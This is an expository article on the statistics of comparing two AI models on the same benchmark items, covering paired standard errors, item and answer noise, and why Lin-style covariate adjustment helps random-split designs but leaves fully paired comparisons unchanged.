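# Covariate adjustment when comparing two AI models on the same test items: precision and valid standard errors

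## What is being compared when two models answer the same items?

Developers and outside evaluators measure AI models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. To compare two models, they usually give both the same benchmark and subtract one average score from the other. Covariate adjustment is a statistical method for making a difference of averages more precise. In a medical trial, for example, an analyst can use regression to remove the part of the outcome associated with patients' ages, which gives a more precise estimate of the treatment's effect. Benchmark questions also differ, especially in difficulty, so adjusting for those differences might make a comparison of two models more precise. Whether it does depends on which questions the comparison is about and on the sources of randomness in the scores.

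An item is one question or task in a benchmark. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a "test item" the same way and a "trial" as a single attempt at one. A score is a model's result on one item, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the average over trials if the model answers the item several times. A covariate is a measured property of an item, such as its difficulty or subject, that an analyst uses to explain why scores vary. The paired difference, D, is model A's score minus model B's score on the same item.

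Take an invented benchmark of 400 items, half easy and half hard, which models A and B each answer once:

| Items | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 168 (84%) | 12 (6%) | 8 (4%) | 12 (6%) | 90% | 88% |
| 200 hard | 64 (32%) | 56 (28%) | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 60% | 42% |
| All 400 | 232 (58%) | 68 (17%) | 28 (7%) | 72 (18%) | 75% | 65% |

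Model A leads by 10 points overall, but by only 2 points on easy items and by 18 on hard ones. The per-item difference D is +1 on the 68 items that only A gets right, −1 on the 28 that only B gets right, and 0 on the other 304. Its average is (68 − 28)/400 = 0.10, which is the overall 10-point lead.

### These items, or items like them

An evaluator can use those 10 points to estimate either of two quantities. The fixed-set target is the average difference between the two models on exactly the items in the benchmark. The item-population target is the average difference over a larger population of items, and the evaluator treats the benchmark as a random sample from that population.

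If each model always gave the same answer when given the same item, the evaluator would know that the fixed-set target is 10 points, with no margin of error. Huang (2026) likewise argues in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* that once a leaderboard's entries, tasks and recorded outcomes are fixed, a comparison is an exact value, and an interval around it has to come from a source of randomness that the analyst declares, such as sampled tasks or repeated runs.

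Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how well the model does on tasks of that kind. A chapter of an online textbook, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, gives the case of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions, and observes that hardly anyone cares about those particular 500. An exception, mentioned in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), is a driving test whose questions the authorities publish in advance, where the aim is to know the list. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) also counts the comparison of two models on the same problems as a fixed-set case. That is right if the claim is only about those problems. But the same 800 answers can support a claim about this benchmark or about tasks of this kind, so sharing the items does not by itself determine which claim is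 being made.

The choice of target changes the width of the interval. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, calls the two targets for a single model "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". NIST's statisticians estimated both for several leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also allow for the selection of the questions, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

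An interval can also be wrong for both targets. Ye cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues on code benchmarks where models attempt each problem many times. Treating each attempt as a separate item gives an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. It is too wide for the fixed problems because it counts differences in difficulty as noise, though a repeat of the test would use the same problems. It is too narrow for new problems because repeated attempts at one problem reveal little about others. Survey statisticians have long distinguished a fixed, finite population from the hypothetical larger one it is drawn from. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), which traces a recent machine-learning method back to survey sampling, warns that an interval for one target need not cover the other.

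### Two sources of chance

Even for the larger claim, the choice of items is only part of the luck. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model can get an item right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, brought a systematic treatment of both sources into the evaluation of language models. Miller supposes that the questions are random draws from an unseen "super-population" and writes the score on an item as

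s = x + ε

where x is the average score the model would get on that item over endless attempts, and ε is the luck of the particular answer. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its own mean. If σ² stands for the variance of ε on a given item, the average score over n independently drawn items has variance

Var(average score) = [Var(x) + average σ²] / n

The first term is item noise (Wang's "data noise"), which exists because some items are harder than others. The second is answer noise (Wang's "prediction noise"), which exists because a model's score on the same item can vary from one answer to the next. Adding items reduces both. Asking each item K times and averaging the scores reduces only the second, to σ²/K. In Miller's illustration, scores are 0 or 1 and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. With one answer per item,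 answer noise then makes up two thirds of the variance.

Item noise is easy to overlook because rerunning the benchmark doesn't reveal it. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52, both answering deterministically. Every rerun would produce the same gap of 2. But each model's number of right answers has a standard deviation of about 5 across fresh draws of 100 such questions, so a gap of 2 is weak evidence of which model would do better on new questions.

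Published intervals differ in which noise they cover. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in business software, ran the whole set five times and computed an interval from the spread of the five averages. The paper states that this interval reflects only run-to-run variation on a fixed set of tasks. *CodeLift* (2026), a paper on training coding models, instead held eight recorded attempts per task fixed and resampled the tasks. By Miller's formula, such an interval also includes some answer noise, because each task's observed average varies with the eight attempts that were recorded.

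Only answer noise matters for the fixed-set target. For the item-population target, variation from sampling the items matters too. With one answer per item, as in the invented example, we cannot tell from the data how much of the variation comes from each source.

### From variance to a confidence interval

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from its target across repeated samples. For an average of n independent values, it is their standard deviation (the square root of their variance) divided by √n. Questions about the same reading passage are not independent and need a different formula. With enough items, Miller's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeatedly drew new samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target.

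For scores of 0 or 1, the variance is the share right times the share wrong. Model A's scores have variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which over 400 items gives a standard error of 2.17 points. Model B's have variance 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and a standard error of 2.38 points. If an analyst treats the two scores as independent and adds the variances, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.1875 + 0.2275)/400], or 3.22 points.

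That calculation would be correct if each model had answered a separate sample of 400 items. Here the models answered the same items, so it counts the variation from item sampling twice. An unusually easy set of items raises both models' averages, and most of that increase cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

### What subtraction removes

The correction follows from a line of algebra. On each item, let u be the distance of A's score from A's average, and v the distance of B's score from B's average. The distance of D from its own average is then u − v, and its square is u² + v² − 2uv. Averaging over the items gives

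Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of uv. It is positive when the two models tend to succeed on the same items and fail on the same items. In the example, both models are right on 58% of items. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75%. The covariance is the difference, 0.0925, so the variance of D is 0.1875 + 0.2275 − 0.185 = 0.23. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √n, which is √(0.23/400), or 2.40 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is 5.3 to 14.7 points, compared with 3.7 to 16.3 from the unpaired formula. To match the paired precision with separate samples, the evaluator would need about 722 items for each model.

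Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the AI model, an effect of the item that all models share, and a remainder. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same item removes the shared effect, whatever its size and even if no one has measured it. In the example, the easy/hard label accounts for 0.0345 of the covariance of 0.0925. The rest comes from finer differences among the items within each half, which subtraction also removes.

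Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item leaves two sources of variation in D. The first is answer noise, which is independent between the two models on a given item, so it adds nothing to their covariance and subtraction does not reduce it. The second is any item property that affects the models unequally. For example, A's lead grows from 2 points to 18 on hard items, so differences in difficulty still contribute to the variation in D.

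Pairing improves precision more when the same items are hard for both models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation in the invented example is 0.45. Mandujano Reyes tested six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subject categories. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference from about 1.57 points to 1.28, although 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without pairing. In the same study, a statistical model whose only question-level covariate was subject gave a standard error of 1.57 points, no better than ignoring the pairing. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30.

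The formula needs item-level records, because two averages do not determine the covariance. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares an image classifier's results before and after the images are altered, gives the limits on the overlap between two sets of right answers. By those limits, two models that score 300 and 260 out of 400 could both be right on anywhere from 160 to 260 items, so the paired standard error could be anywhere from 3.84 points (at 160) to 1.50 points (at 260). *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of automated grading, had to use unpaired intervals to compare two runs because the first run's verdicts on individual questions no longer existed.

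None of this algebra is new. Wang describes the methods as standard textbook material that Miller set out clearly for language models, and Miller recommends the paired standard error wherever evaluators can compute it. A preference for within-item comparisons is also one of the stated governing principles of evalstats, a statistics package presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

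### How large the two noises are

Miller's paper supplies formulas and mostly fictional data. Wang measured the quantities, using millions of question-level results and every pair of models on each benchmark. For a paired difference the split reads

Var(A − B) = item noise in the difference + answer noise in the difference

where the first term is the variance across items of the two models' *expected* difference, and the second is the average variance from regenerating the answers.

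On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models that each solve about half has an unpaired standard error of roughly 6 points. Pairing reduces it to 4, and averaging over many answers to each problem as well reduces it to 1 or 2. The smallest difference that is significant at the usual level therefore falls from 12 points to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, estimates from about 1,000 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems typically put the standard error from answers at more than twice the standard error from items. If the ratio is exactly two, answer noise makes up four fifths of the variance of D when each model answers each item once, and no covariate that describes the items can explain that part.

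The balance between answer noise and item noise can change with the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, answer noise dominated at a high temperature and item noise dominated at a low one, while the total stayed about the same. Wang also found that the paired variance of single answers is usually close to the variance of one model's scores alone. The invented example fits this pattern fairly well, with 2.40 points for the difference and 2.17 and 2.38 for the separate models.

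### Drawing items and assigning them

The discussion so far concerns random sampling, which determines which items enter the benchmark. Random assignment is a separate process that determines which model answers which item. Sävje, in *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (2021), criticizes much of the literature on cause and effect for treating the two as the same.

In a drug trial, each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody observes what would have happened to that patient under the other. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey, Imbens and Wooldridge, 2017) calls the resulting uncertainty design-based and distinguishes it from the uncertainty that comes from observing only part of a population. When both models answer all 400 items, we observe both results for every item, so there is no uncertainty from assignment.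 The only remaining uncertainty comes from which items were drawn and from randomness in the models' answers.

An evaluator short of money could assign items to models at random, sending 200 of the 400 items to model A and the other 200 to model B. The assignment would be random even if someone had picked the 400 items by hand. An evaluator who instead draws 400 items at random from a large bank and gives all of them to both models has random sampling but no random assignment. The precision guarantee of the Lin estimator, the regression adjustment that trial statisticians use, applies to the first design.

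## How can covariate adjustment be guaranteed never to lose precision?

When an evaluator splits 400 items at random between two models, one model may happen to receive more of the hard ones. The difference between the two averages then partly reflects the luck of the split, as it does in a drug trial when one group of patients turns out slightly younger. The traditional remedy goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the early 1930s. Analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, fits one regression to all the data:

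outcome = constant + effect × group + slope × covariate + error

Here "group" is 1 for the drug and 0 for the placebo, and the fitted effect is the adjusted estimate. The usual argument for ANCOVA, that it removes the noise the covariate can predict, depends on the equation being true. The outcome must follow a straight line in the covariate, with the same slope in both groups. In the invented benchmark the slopes differ, because model A scores 30 points lower on hard items than on easy ones and model B scores 46 points lower.

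### Freedman's critique

Freedman (2008), in *On Regression Adjustments in Experiments with Several Treatments*, analyzed regression adjustment without those assumptions. He used Jerzy Neyman's 1923 model, in which each subject has a fixed response to each treatment and all the uncertainty is design-based. The subjects in the trial are the whole population of interest, as the items are for the fixed-set target.

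Under this model, adjustment can make an estimate less precise, however large the trial is. In large samples, this can happen only if the difference between the treatments varies from subject to subject. Freedman gives an example of this loss with three groups of equal size.

The ordinary regression standard error can also be too large or too small. In one of Freedman's examples, a quarter of the subjects receive treatment A, half receive B and a quarter receive C. The true variance of the estimated difference between A and C is 6/n, where n is the number of subjects, but the regression formula gives 8/n. If the responses to B vary less, the formula gives 5/n, although the true variance is still 6/n. The formula pools the variation from all three groups, so the responses to B affect the apparent precision of a comparison that doesn't involve B.

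Finally, the adjusted estimate is biased in small samples. Freedman constructs a trial of six subjects, four of whom receive treatment C. The true average response to C is 3.33, but the regression estimate averages 2.91 over the possible assignments. He advises reporting the plain averages first and using regression only afterwards.

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, agreed with that advice but argued that in large samples all three problems are either minor or easy to fix. In his account, fitting a straight line does little harm. Precision suffers because ANCOVA forces both groups to share one slope, and giving each group its own slope fixes this. Yang and Tsiatis had published similar results in 2001 for subjects drawn from an infinite population, but those results were not widely known, and Freedman seems to have been unaware of them.

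### From leaves to treatment groups

Lin explains the estimator through an old problem in survey sampling. In 1937 a researcher named Watson wanted the average surface area of the leaves on a plant. Measuring a leaf's area takes a long time, but weighing it is quick, so Watson weighed all the leaves and measured the area of only a small random sample. If the sampled leaves happen to be heavier than average, they are probably also larger than average, and the weights show by how much to correct:

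adjusted mean area = sample mean area + slope × (mean weight of all leaves − mean weight of sampled leaves)

The slope comes from regressing area on weight among the sampled leaves. Suppose the sampled leaves average 50 square centimetres and 1.1 grams, all the leaves average 1.0 gram, and the slope is 40 square centimetres per gram. The adjusted mean is then 50 + 40 × (1.0 − 1.1) = 46 square centimetres.

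A randomised experiment contains two such samples. Group A is a random sample of all the units and shows how units respond to treatment A. Group B does the same for treatment B. The experimenter knows the covariate for every unit in both groups, as Watson knew every leaf's weight, so we can correct each group's mean separately, using a slope from that group alone. The Lin estimator is the difference between the two corrected means.

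If the invented benchmark's items are split at random, 200 to each model, model A might get 90 hard items and model B 110. If each model keeps its usual success rates on easy and hard items, A scores 76.5% and B 62.7%, an apparent lead of 13.8 points. Hard items make up 45% of A's share and 50% of the whole benchmark, so A's adjusted mean is 76.5 − 30 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 75.0%. B's is 62.7 − 46 × (0.50 − 0.55) = 65.0%. The adjusted lead is 10 points, the same as in the full table. When the covariate only sorts units into categories, the Lin estimator is equivalent to comparing the groups within each category and averaging the differences, weighted by category size. Survey statisticians call this poststratification.

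A single regression gives the same number. The analyst centres the covariate by subtracting its overall mean, then regresses the outcome on the group, the centred covariate and the product of the two. The product, called the interaction term, allows the slopes to differ. The coefficient on the group is the Lin estimate. When the slopes differ, the gap between the two fitted lines depends on the covariate value, and centring makes the coefficient equal the gap at the covariate's mean.

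Ye, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Better Practice of Covariate Adjustment in Analyzing Randomized Clinical Trials*, call this method ANHECOVA, for "analysis of heterogeneous covariance". They stress that it is an old idea under a new name, and extend the theory to trials with several treatments and to more elaborate ways of randomising patients.

### Why the correction can only remove variance

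The proof for a single group takes a few lines. Let ȳ be group A's mean outcome, x̄ its mean covariate, and m the mean covariate of all n units. For any slope b that we fix in advance, the correction is

C = b × (x̄ − m)

Random assignment makes x̄ equal to m on average, so C is an estimate of zero. Subtracting it cannot shift the average of the estimate, whatever the value of b. It can only change the variance:

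Var(ȳ − C) = Var(ȳ) + Var(C) − 2Cov(ȳ, C)

If k of the n units are in group A, write f for 1/k − 1/n. Random assignment then gives Var(x̄ − m) = f × Var(X) and Cov(ȳ, x̄ − m) = f × Cov(X, Y), where X and Y are the covariate and the outcome of a single unit under treatment A. Putting these in,

Var(ȳ − C) = Var(ȳ) + f × [b²Var(X) − 2bCov(X, Y)]

The bracket is a parabola in b. It equals zero at b = 0, where there is no adjustment. It is lowest at b = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), which is the slope that least squares estimates, and it returns to zero at twice that slope. At the lowest point Cov(ȳ, C) is exactly equal to Var(C), so

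Var(adjusted mean) = Var(ȳ) − Var(C)

Ye and colleagues base their explanation on this identity. A variance cannot be negative, so the correction either lowers the variance or leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the outcome is not linear in the covariate, because the proof requires only the best-fitting line, and the least-squares slope describes that line even when the true relationship is a curve.

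We still have to get from one mean to a difference between two. Lower variances for both means do not settle the matter, because the two corrections depend on the same split of the units. Let p be the share of units in group A, α the least-squares slope in group A, β the slope in group B, and g the gap between the groups' covariate means (A's minus B's). The two groups make up the whole, so A's mean lies (1 − p) × g above the overall mean and B's lies p × g below it. The Lin estimator is therefore

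difference in means − c × g, where c = (1 − p)α + pβ

*Covariate Adjustment Cannot Hurt*, a 2025 paper on experiments in which units affect one another, rewrites the estimator in the same way, as a difference in means with one combined coefficient. The gap g also averages zero over random assignments, so the variance is again a parabola, this time in c. Its lowest point is at Cov(difference in means, g)/Var(g), and under random assignment that ratio works out to (1 − p)α + pβ, the value the Lin estimator uses. The variance falls by

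c² × Var(g) = c² × Var(X) / [n × p × (1 − p)]

For the split benchmark, c is −0.38, halfway between −0.30 and −0.46, and the variance of the easy/hard label is 0.25. If the 400 items are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of A's lead falls from 4.56 points to 4.14.

In practice we have to estimate α and β from the same data, which adds some error. But that error is multiplied by g before it enters the estimate. The error and g each shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so their product shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 100 times as many units, the standard error becomes 10 times smaller and the extra error about 100 times smaller. In a large enough sample the extra error is negligible, so the large-sample variance of the Lin estimator is still at most that of the unadjusted difference.

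The gain is zero when the covariate predicts nothing, or when the slopes have opposite signs and (1 − p)α exactly cancels pβ.

### How a shared slope loses precision

ANCOVA also subtracts a multiple of g, but in large samples its slope is close to pα + (1 − p)β, whereas the right slope swaps the weights to give (1 − p)α + pβ. The larger group has more influence on ANCOVA's shared slope because it supplies most of the data, but the smaller group needs the larger correction because its covariate mean tends to lie further from the overall mean.

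Lin illustrates this with a slope of 10 in group A and 2 in group B. Suppose that A's covariate mean falls 1 unit below the overall mean:

| | Equal groups | Group A nine times larger |
|---|---|---|
| B's covariate mean, compared with the overall mean | 1 above | 9 above |
| Separate slopes: change to A's mean | +10 | +10 |
| Separate slopes: change to B's mean | −2 | −18 |
| **Separate slopes: change to A minus B** | **+12** | **+28** |
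| Shared slope | 6 | 9.2 |
| Shared slope: change to A's mean | +6 | +9.2 |
| Shared slope: change to B's mean | −6 | −82.8 |
| **Shared slope: change to A minus B** | **+12** | **+92** |

With equal groups, the shared slope corrects A's mean by 4 too little and B's by 4 too much, and the errors cancel in the difference. With a 9 to 1 split they don't cancel, and the shared slope is 9.2, more than three times the ideal c of 2.8. The variance is a parabola in c, so any correction more than twice the ideal size is worse than none. Compared with no correction, separate slopes lower the variance by 2.8² = 7.8 times Var(g), while the shared slope raises it by 9.2² − 2 × 2.8 × 9.2 = 33.1 times Var(g).

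*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2025) gives the general formula and identifies two cases in which a shared slope is safe: when the groups are the same size, and when their slopes are equal. For two groups of the same size, Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan see a case for ANCOVA, because it has the same large-sample variance as separate slopes and fewer quantities to estimate. *Regression adjustment in covariate-adaptive randomized experiments with missing covariates* (2025) similarly reports that separate slopes are usually more precise than a shared slope when group sizes differ, and equivalent to it in large samples when they are equal.

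The exception for equal groups doesn't extend to three or more treatments. A shared slope then depends partly on groups outside the comparison, so data from treatment B can distort the difference between A and C. Ye and colleagues simulated three-arm trials from the records of 481 placebo patients and found that, with equal arms, ANCOVA was sometimes less precise than no adjustment. They also point out that drug regulators have given conflicting advice. The European Medicines Agency's 2015 guideline advised against including interactions between treatment and covariates in the primary analysis, while the US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 draft allowed them.

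### Lin's simulation

The harm from a shared slope can be large, as Lin showed with a simulation that was deliberately hard on regression. It had 1,000 subjects and one covariate, spread evenly between −4 and 4. The outcomes followed exponential curves, so a straight line fitted badly, and the best-fitting slopes had opposite signs, 1.06 under treatment A and −0.73 under treatment B. Lin then assigned the subjects to the two treatments at random 40,000 times for each of five splits. These are the standard deviations that the theory predicts, multiplied by 1,000:

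| Share of subjects in group A | 75% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted difference | 93 | 49 | 52 | 78 | 143 |
| Shared slope (ANCOVA) | 171 | 72 | 46 | 79 | 180 |
| Separate slopes (Lin estimator) | 80 | 49 | 46 | 58 | 98 |

The simulated values all came within 1 of the predictions. With 75% of the subjects in group A, ANCOVA would need more than three times as many subjects to match the precision of no adjustment. The formulas above give an ideal combined slope of 0.25 × 1.06 − 0.75 × 0.73 = −0.28 but a shared slope of 0.75 × 1.06 − 0.25 × 0.73 = +0.61, so ANCOVA corrects in the wrong direction. With 60% in group A, the ideal slope is almost zero, and the Lin estimator neither gains nor loses precision.

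Few real experiments are this extreme. With one covariate, ANCOVA can do worse than no adjustment only if more than three quarters of the subjects are in one group, or if the covariate varies more closely with the treatment effect than with the outcome. Lin also reanalysed data on 157 male students from a trial of financial incentives at a Canadian university, with high-school grades as the covariate. Both kinds of adjustment lowered the standard error from 0.158 to 0.146 grade points. Such small gains are common in social experiments, where covariates often predict the outcome only weakly.

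### The other two complaints

Lin addresses the problem with ordinary standard errors by replacing them with the robust standard error from the Huber-White sandwich formula. In large samples, this standard error is either correct or too large for inference about the units in the experiment, with or without interactions. It can be too large because the true variance depends partly on how much the treatment effect varies from unit to unit, and nobody observes both responses of the same unit. Bai and colleagues warn that the formula omits one source of variation in the Lin estimator when the units are a sample from a larger population.

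The small-sample bias remains, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the standard error. In the simulation with 75% of the subjects in group A, the Lin estimator's bias was about 5 on the scale of the table, and its standard deviation was 81. For the Canadian students, Lin estimated the bias at 0.0002 grade points.

### Conditions and limits

The correction estimates zero because items are assigned to models at random. If someone deliberately sends the harder items to model A, the covariate gap no longer averages zero, and the first step of the proof fails. The outcomes can be of almost any kind. Freedman notes that his theory applies equally to outcomes of 0 or 1, the form that most benchmark scores take. Randomisation justifies the assumptions of neither linear nor logistic regression, and he suspected that linear regression was the safer choice, though logistic regression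 may seem more natural for such data.

The guarantee also requires large groups, few covariates and no extreme outliers. Each covariate adds two slopes to estimate, one per group, and the error from estimating them is negligible only when both groups are much larger than the number of covariates. *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) warns that in moderate-sized samples the interactions can make the estimate unstable, because a few units with unusual covariate values can strongly influence the slopes. The paper's alternative method estimates each unit's adjustment without using that unit's own outcome, which removes the bias, and shrinks the slopes to limit the influence of unusual units.

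In large samples, an extra covariate never reduces precision, so large-sample theory gives no reason to stop adding them. *COADVISE* (2025), which presents a method for choosing covariates in trials, notes that adjusting for many covariates can make the estimate worse in smaller samples. The paper on incomplete covariate data also cautions that its variance formula for the separate-slopes regression may underestimate the variance when there are many covariates relative to the sample size, which would make the standard error too small.

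Adjusting for a covariate that only weakly predicts the outcome improves precision little, even when all the conditions hold. *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* (2026) compared the unadjusted, shared-slope and separate-slope regressions in two simulated settings. In one, the covariates were informative, and separate slopes gave the least variable estimates and the shortest intervals. In the other, a marketplace, the covariates added little predictive power, and all three regressions performed about equally well.

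### Comparisons based on wins

The guarantee so far concerns a difference between two means. Ye and colleagues extend it to other quantities that depend only on the group means, such as their ratio. Some trials, though, use outcomes that are hard to average, for example a ranking that puts survival ahead of symptoms. Analysts then compare every treated patient with every untreated patient, score each pair as a win, a loss or a tie by a rule chosen in advance, and average the scores. (Unlike the paired difference D, each score here compares two different patients.)

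Chen and Li (2026), in *Design-based theory for covariate adjustment in generalized pairwise comparisons*, proved that the obvious regressions for such measures are not guaranteed to avoid losing precision. One adapts the Lin estimator to pairs, regressing each pair's score on the difference between the two patients' covariates, with interactions. Another averages each patient's scores against the opposite group, then regresses those averages on the patients' own covariates within a single group.

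Adjustment can again lose precision by weighting two slopes badly. Each patient has one average score if treated and compared with untreated patients, and another if untreated and compared with treated patients. The covariate may predict these two scores with different slopes. As with ordinary means, the best correction weights the two slopes by (1 − p) and p, where p is now the share of patients who receive the treatment. The pair-level regression always weights them equally, so it is optimal only when the groups are the same size or the slopes are equal. The single-group regression uses only one of the slopes.

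Chen and Li calculated how adjustment changes the variance in a simulated population of 500 units, with 70% in the treated group. When the main covariate had opposite effects on the outcome under the two treatments, one version of the single-group regression had 2.69 times the variance of the unadjusted estimate, while the best linear correction reduced the variance by 14%. In a milder case, where the opposite effects differed in strength, the pair-level regression raised the variance by 8% and the best linear correction reduced it by 2%.

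Weighting the slopes by the actual split restores the guarantee against losing precision for any scoring rule, but still only in large samples. In a sleep apnoea trial with 120 patients and a few demographic covariates, Chen and Li's estimator changed the estimated standard error of the win measure by between −3.4% and +2.5%, depending on the rule. If the score for a pair is one patient's outcome minus the other's, the average over all pairs is the ordinary difference in means, and their estimator differs from the Lin estimator only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

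## What does the adjustment do when both models answer every item?

When both models answer all 400 items, the Lin estimator has nothing to correct. In a split design, it corrects for one model happening to receive harder items than the other. Here both models receive the same items, half of which are hard.

The proof takes two lines. With the slopes α and β defined as before, the estimator subtracts α × (x̄_A − m) from model A's average score and β × (x̄_B − m) from B's, where x̄_A and x̄_B are the mean covariates of the items each model answered and m is the mean over all the data. If both models answer every item, x̄_A = x̄_B = m and both corrections are zero, so

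Lin estimate = A's average − B's average = average of D

This equality is exact for a benchmark of any size and for any slopes. ANCOVA gives the same estimate because its shared slope multiplies the difference in covariate means, which is zero. Adding more covariates or their squares doesn't change the estimate either, since each also has the same mean for both models. Fitting a separate logistic regression to each model's scores and averaging the predicted probabilities over the items also gives the same estimate. The average prediction from a logistic regression with a constant equals the average observed score, so the difference between the models is again the average of D.

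The never-lose guarantee therefore still holds, but adjustment leaves the variance unchanged. Adjustment reduces the variance by c² × Var(g), where g is the gap between the two models' covariate means, and g is zero in every sample when both models answer every item. When an evaluator instead splits 400 items at random between the models, the share of hard items typically differs by about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation of g), and adjustment removes the noise that this causes.

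The equality requires complete data. If model B times out on some hard items and the analyst drops only B's rows, the two covariate means differ and the estimator adjusts B's average. No random process determined which answers are missing, so the guarantee doesn't cover that adjustment.

### One regression on the differences

The same fact appears if we reduce each item to its paired difference and fit

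D = intercept + slope × (x − x̄) + error

A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages. The centred covariate is zero at the average covariate, so the intercept is the average of D. Fogarty (2017), in *On mitigating the analytical limitations of finely stratified experiments*, states that the intercept equals the sample mean with any number of centred covariates, or none, because centred covariates are orthogonal to the constant.

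The slope of this regression is α − β. In the running example it is −30 − (−46) = 16 points, the amount by which A's lead on hard items (18 points) exceeds its lead on easy ones (2 points). The slope shows where the lead comes from, but including the covariate does not make the estimate of the overall lead more precise. Software will usually report a smaller standard error for the intercept after the covariate is added. When the target is the item population, this is a warning sign, because the estimate has not changed.

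If an analyst codes easy items as 0 and hard items as 1 and forgets to centre this variable, the intercept is A's lead on easy items (2 points) instead of its average lead over all items (10 points). The analyst could then wrongly conclude that "controlling for difficulty" removed most of A's lead.

### Two ways to spend 400 answers

Adjustment adds nothing to a paired comparison, but it does help a split one. An evaluator who can afford 400 answers might therefore ask whether to give 200 items to both models, or to split 400 items between them and adjust for difficulty. For the item-population target, the example gives:

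| Design | Different items | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer 200 items | 200 | 400 | 3.39 points |
| Random split, unadjusted | 400 | 400 | 4.56 points |
| Random split, Lin adjustment for difficulty | 400 | 400 | 4.14 points |
| Both models answer 400 items | 400 | 800 | 2.40 points |

Pairing is clearly more precise, even though it uses half as many items. Matching its 3.39 points would take about 596 answers with the adjusted split and about 722 with the unadjusted one. If items are scarce and answers are inexpensive, the case for pairing is even stronger, because both models can answer all 400 items.

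To see when this ranking could reverse, divide each model's score into a part that the covariate predicts and a residual, which is whatever is left over. Let V be the variance of the covariate, R the covariance of the two models' residuals on the same item, and N the number of answers from each model. For the paired design,

Var(paired) = [Var(residual of A) + Var(residual of B) − 2R + (α − β)²V] / N

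The split design uses 2N items. Its unadjusted variance is [Var(A) + Var(B)]/N, where Var(A) = α²V + Var(residual of A), and likewise for B with β. With an even split, the Lin adjustment removes (α + β)²V/(2N). Since α² + β² − (α + β)²/2 = (α − β)²/2, this leaves

Var(adjusted split) = [Var(residual of A) + Var(residual of B) + (α − β)²V/2] / N

The two formulas differ in two places. Pairing subtracts 2R, which the split design cannot do because its residuals come from different items. The split design halves the slope-difference term, (α − β)²V. That term exists because A's lead depends on difficulty, so the estimate depends on how difficult the sampled items happen to be, and a sample of twice as many items is more representative. Pairing is therefore more precise when

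4R > (α − β)²V

and the adjusted split is more precise when the inequality runs the other way. In the example:

| Part of the variance (before dividing by 200) | Paired | Adjusted split |
|---|---|---|
| Residual variances of A and B | 0.3396 | 0.3396 |
| Twice the residual covariance | −0.1160 | none |
| Slope-difference term | 0.0064 | 0.0032 |
| **Total** | **0.2300** | **0.3428** |

Here 4R is 0.232, far larger than (α − β)²V, which is 0.0064. With R unchanged, A's lead would have to differ by about 96 points between easy and hard items for the split design to be as precise.

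R is large because the label "hard" is crude. It misses the finer differences within each half, which subtraction removes and regression on the label cannot. A better covariate lowers R. If it captured everything that makes an item hard for both models, R would be zero and the adjusted split would be as precise as pairing, or more precise if the slopes differed. The labels that come with benchmarks often capture much less, as subject did in Mandujano Reyes's study. R could also be negative if items that are unexpectedly hard for one model tend to be unexpectedly easy for the other, and splitting would then always be more precise. But Anthropic reports positive correlations between frontier models' scores, which suggests that a negative R is unusual, at least with a crude covariate.

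Answer noise doesn't change which design is more precise, because it adds the same amount to the residual variances in both designs and nothing to R. But it makes the choice matter less, because both standard errors grow.

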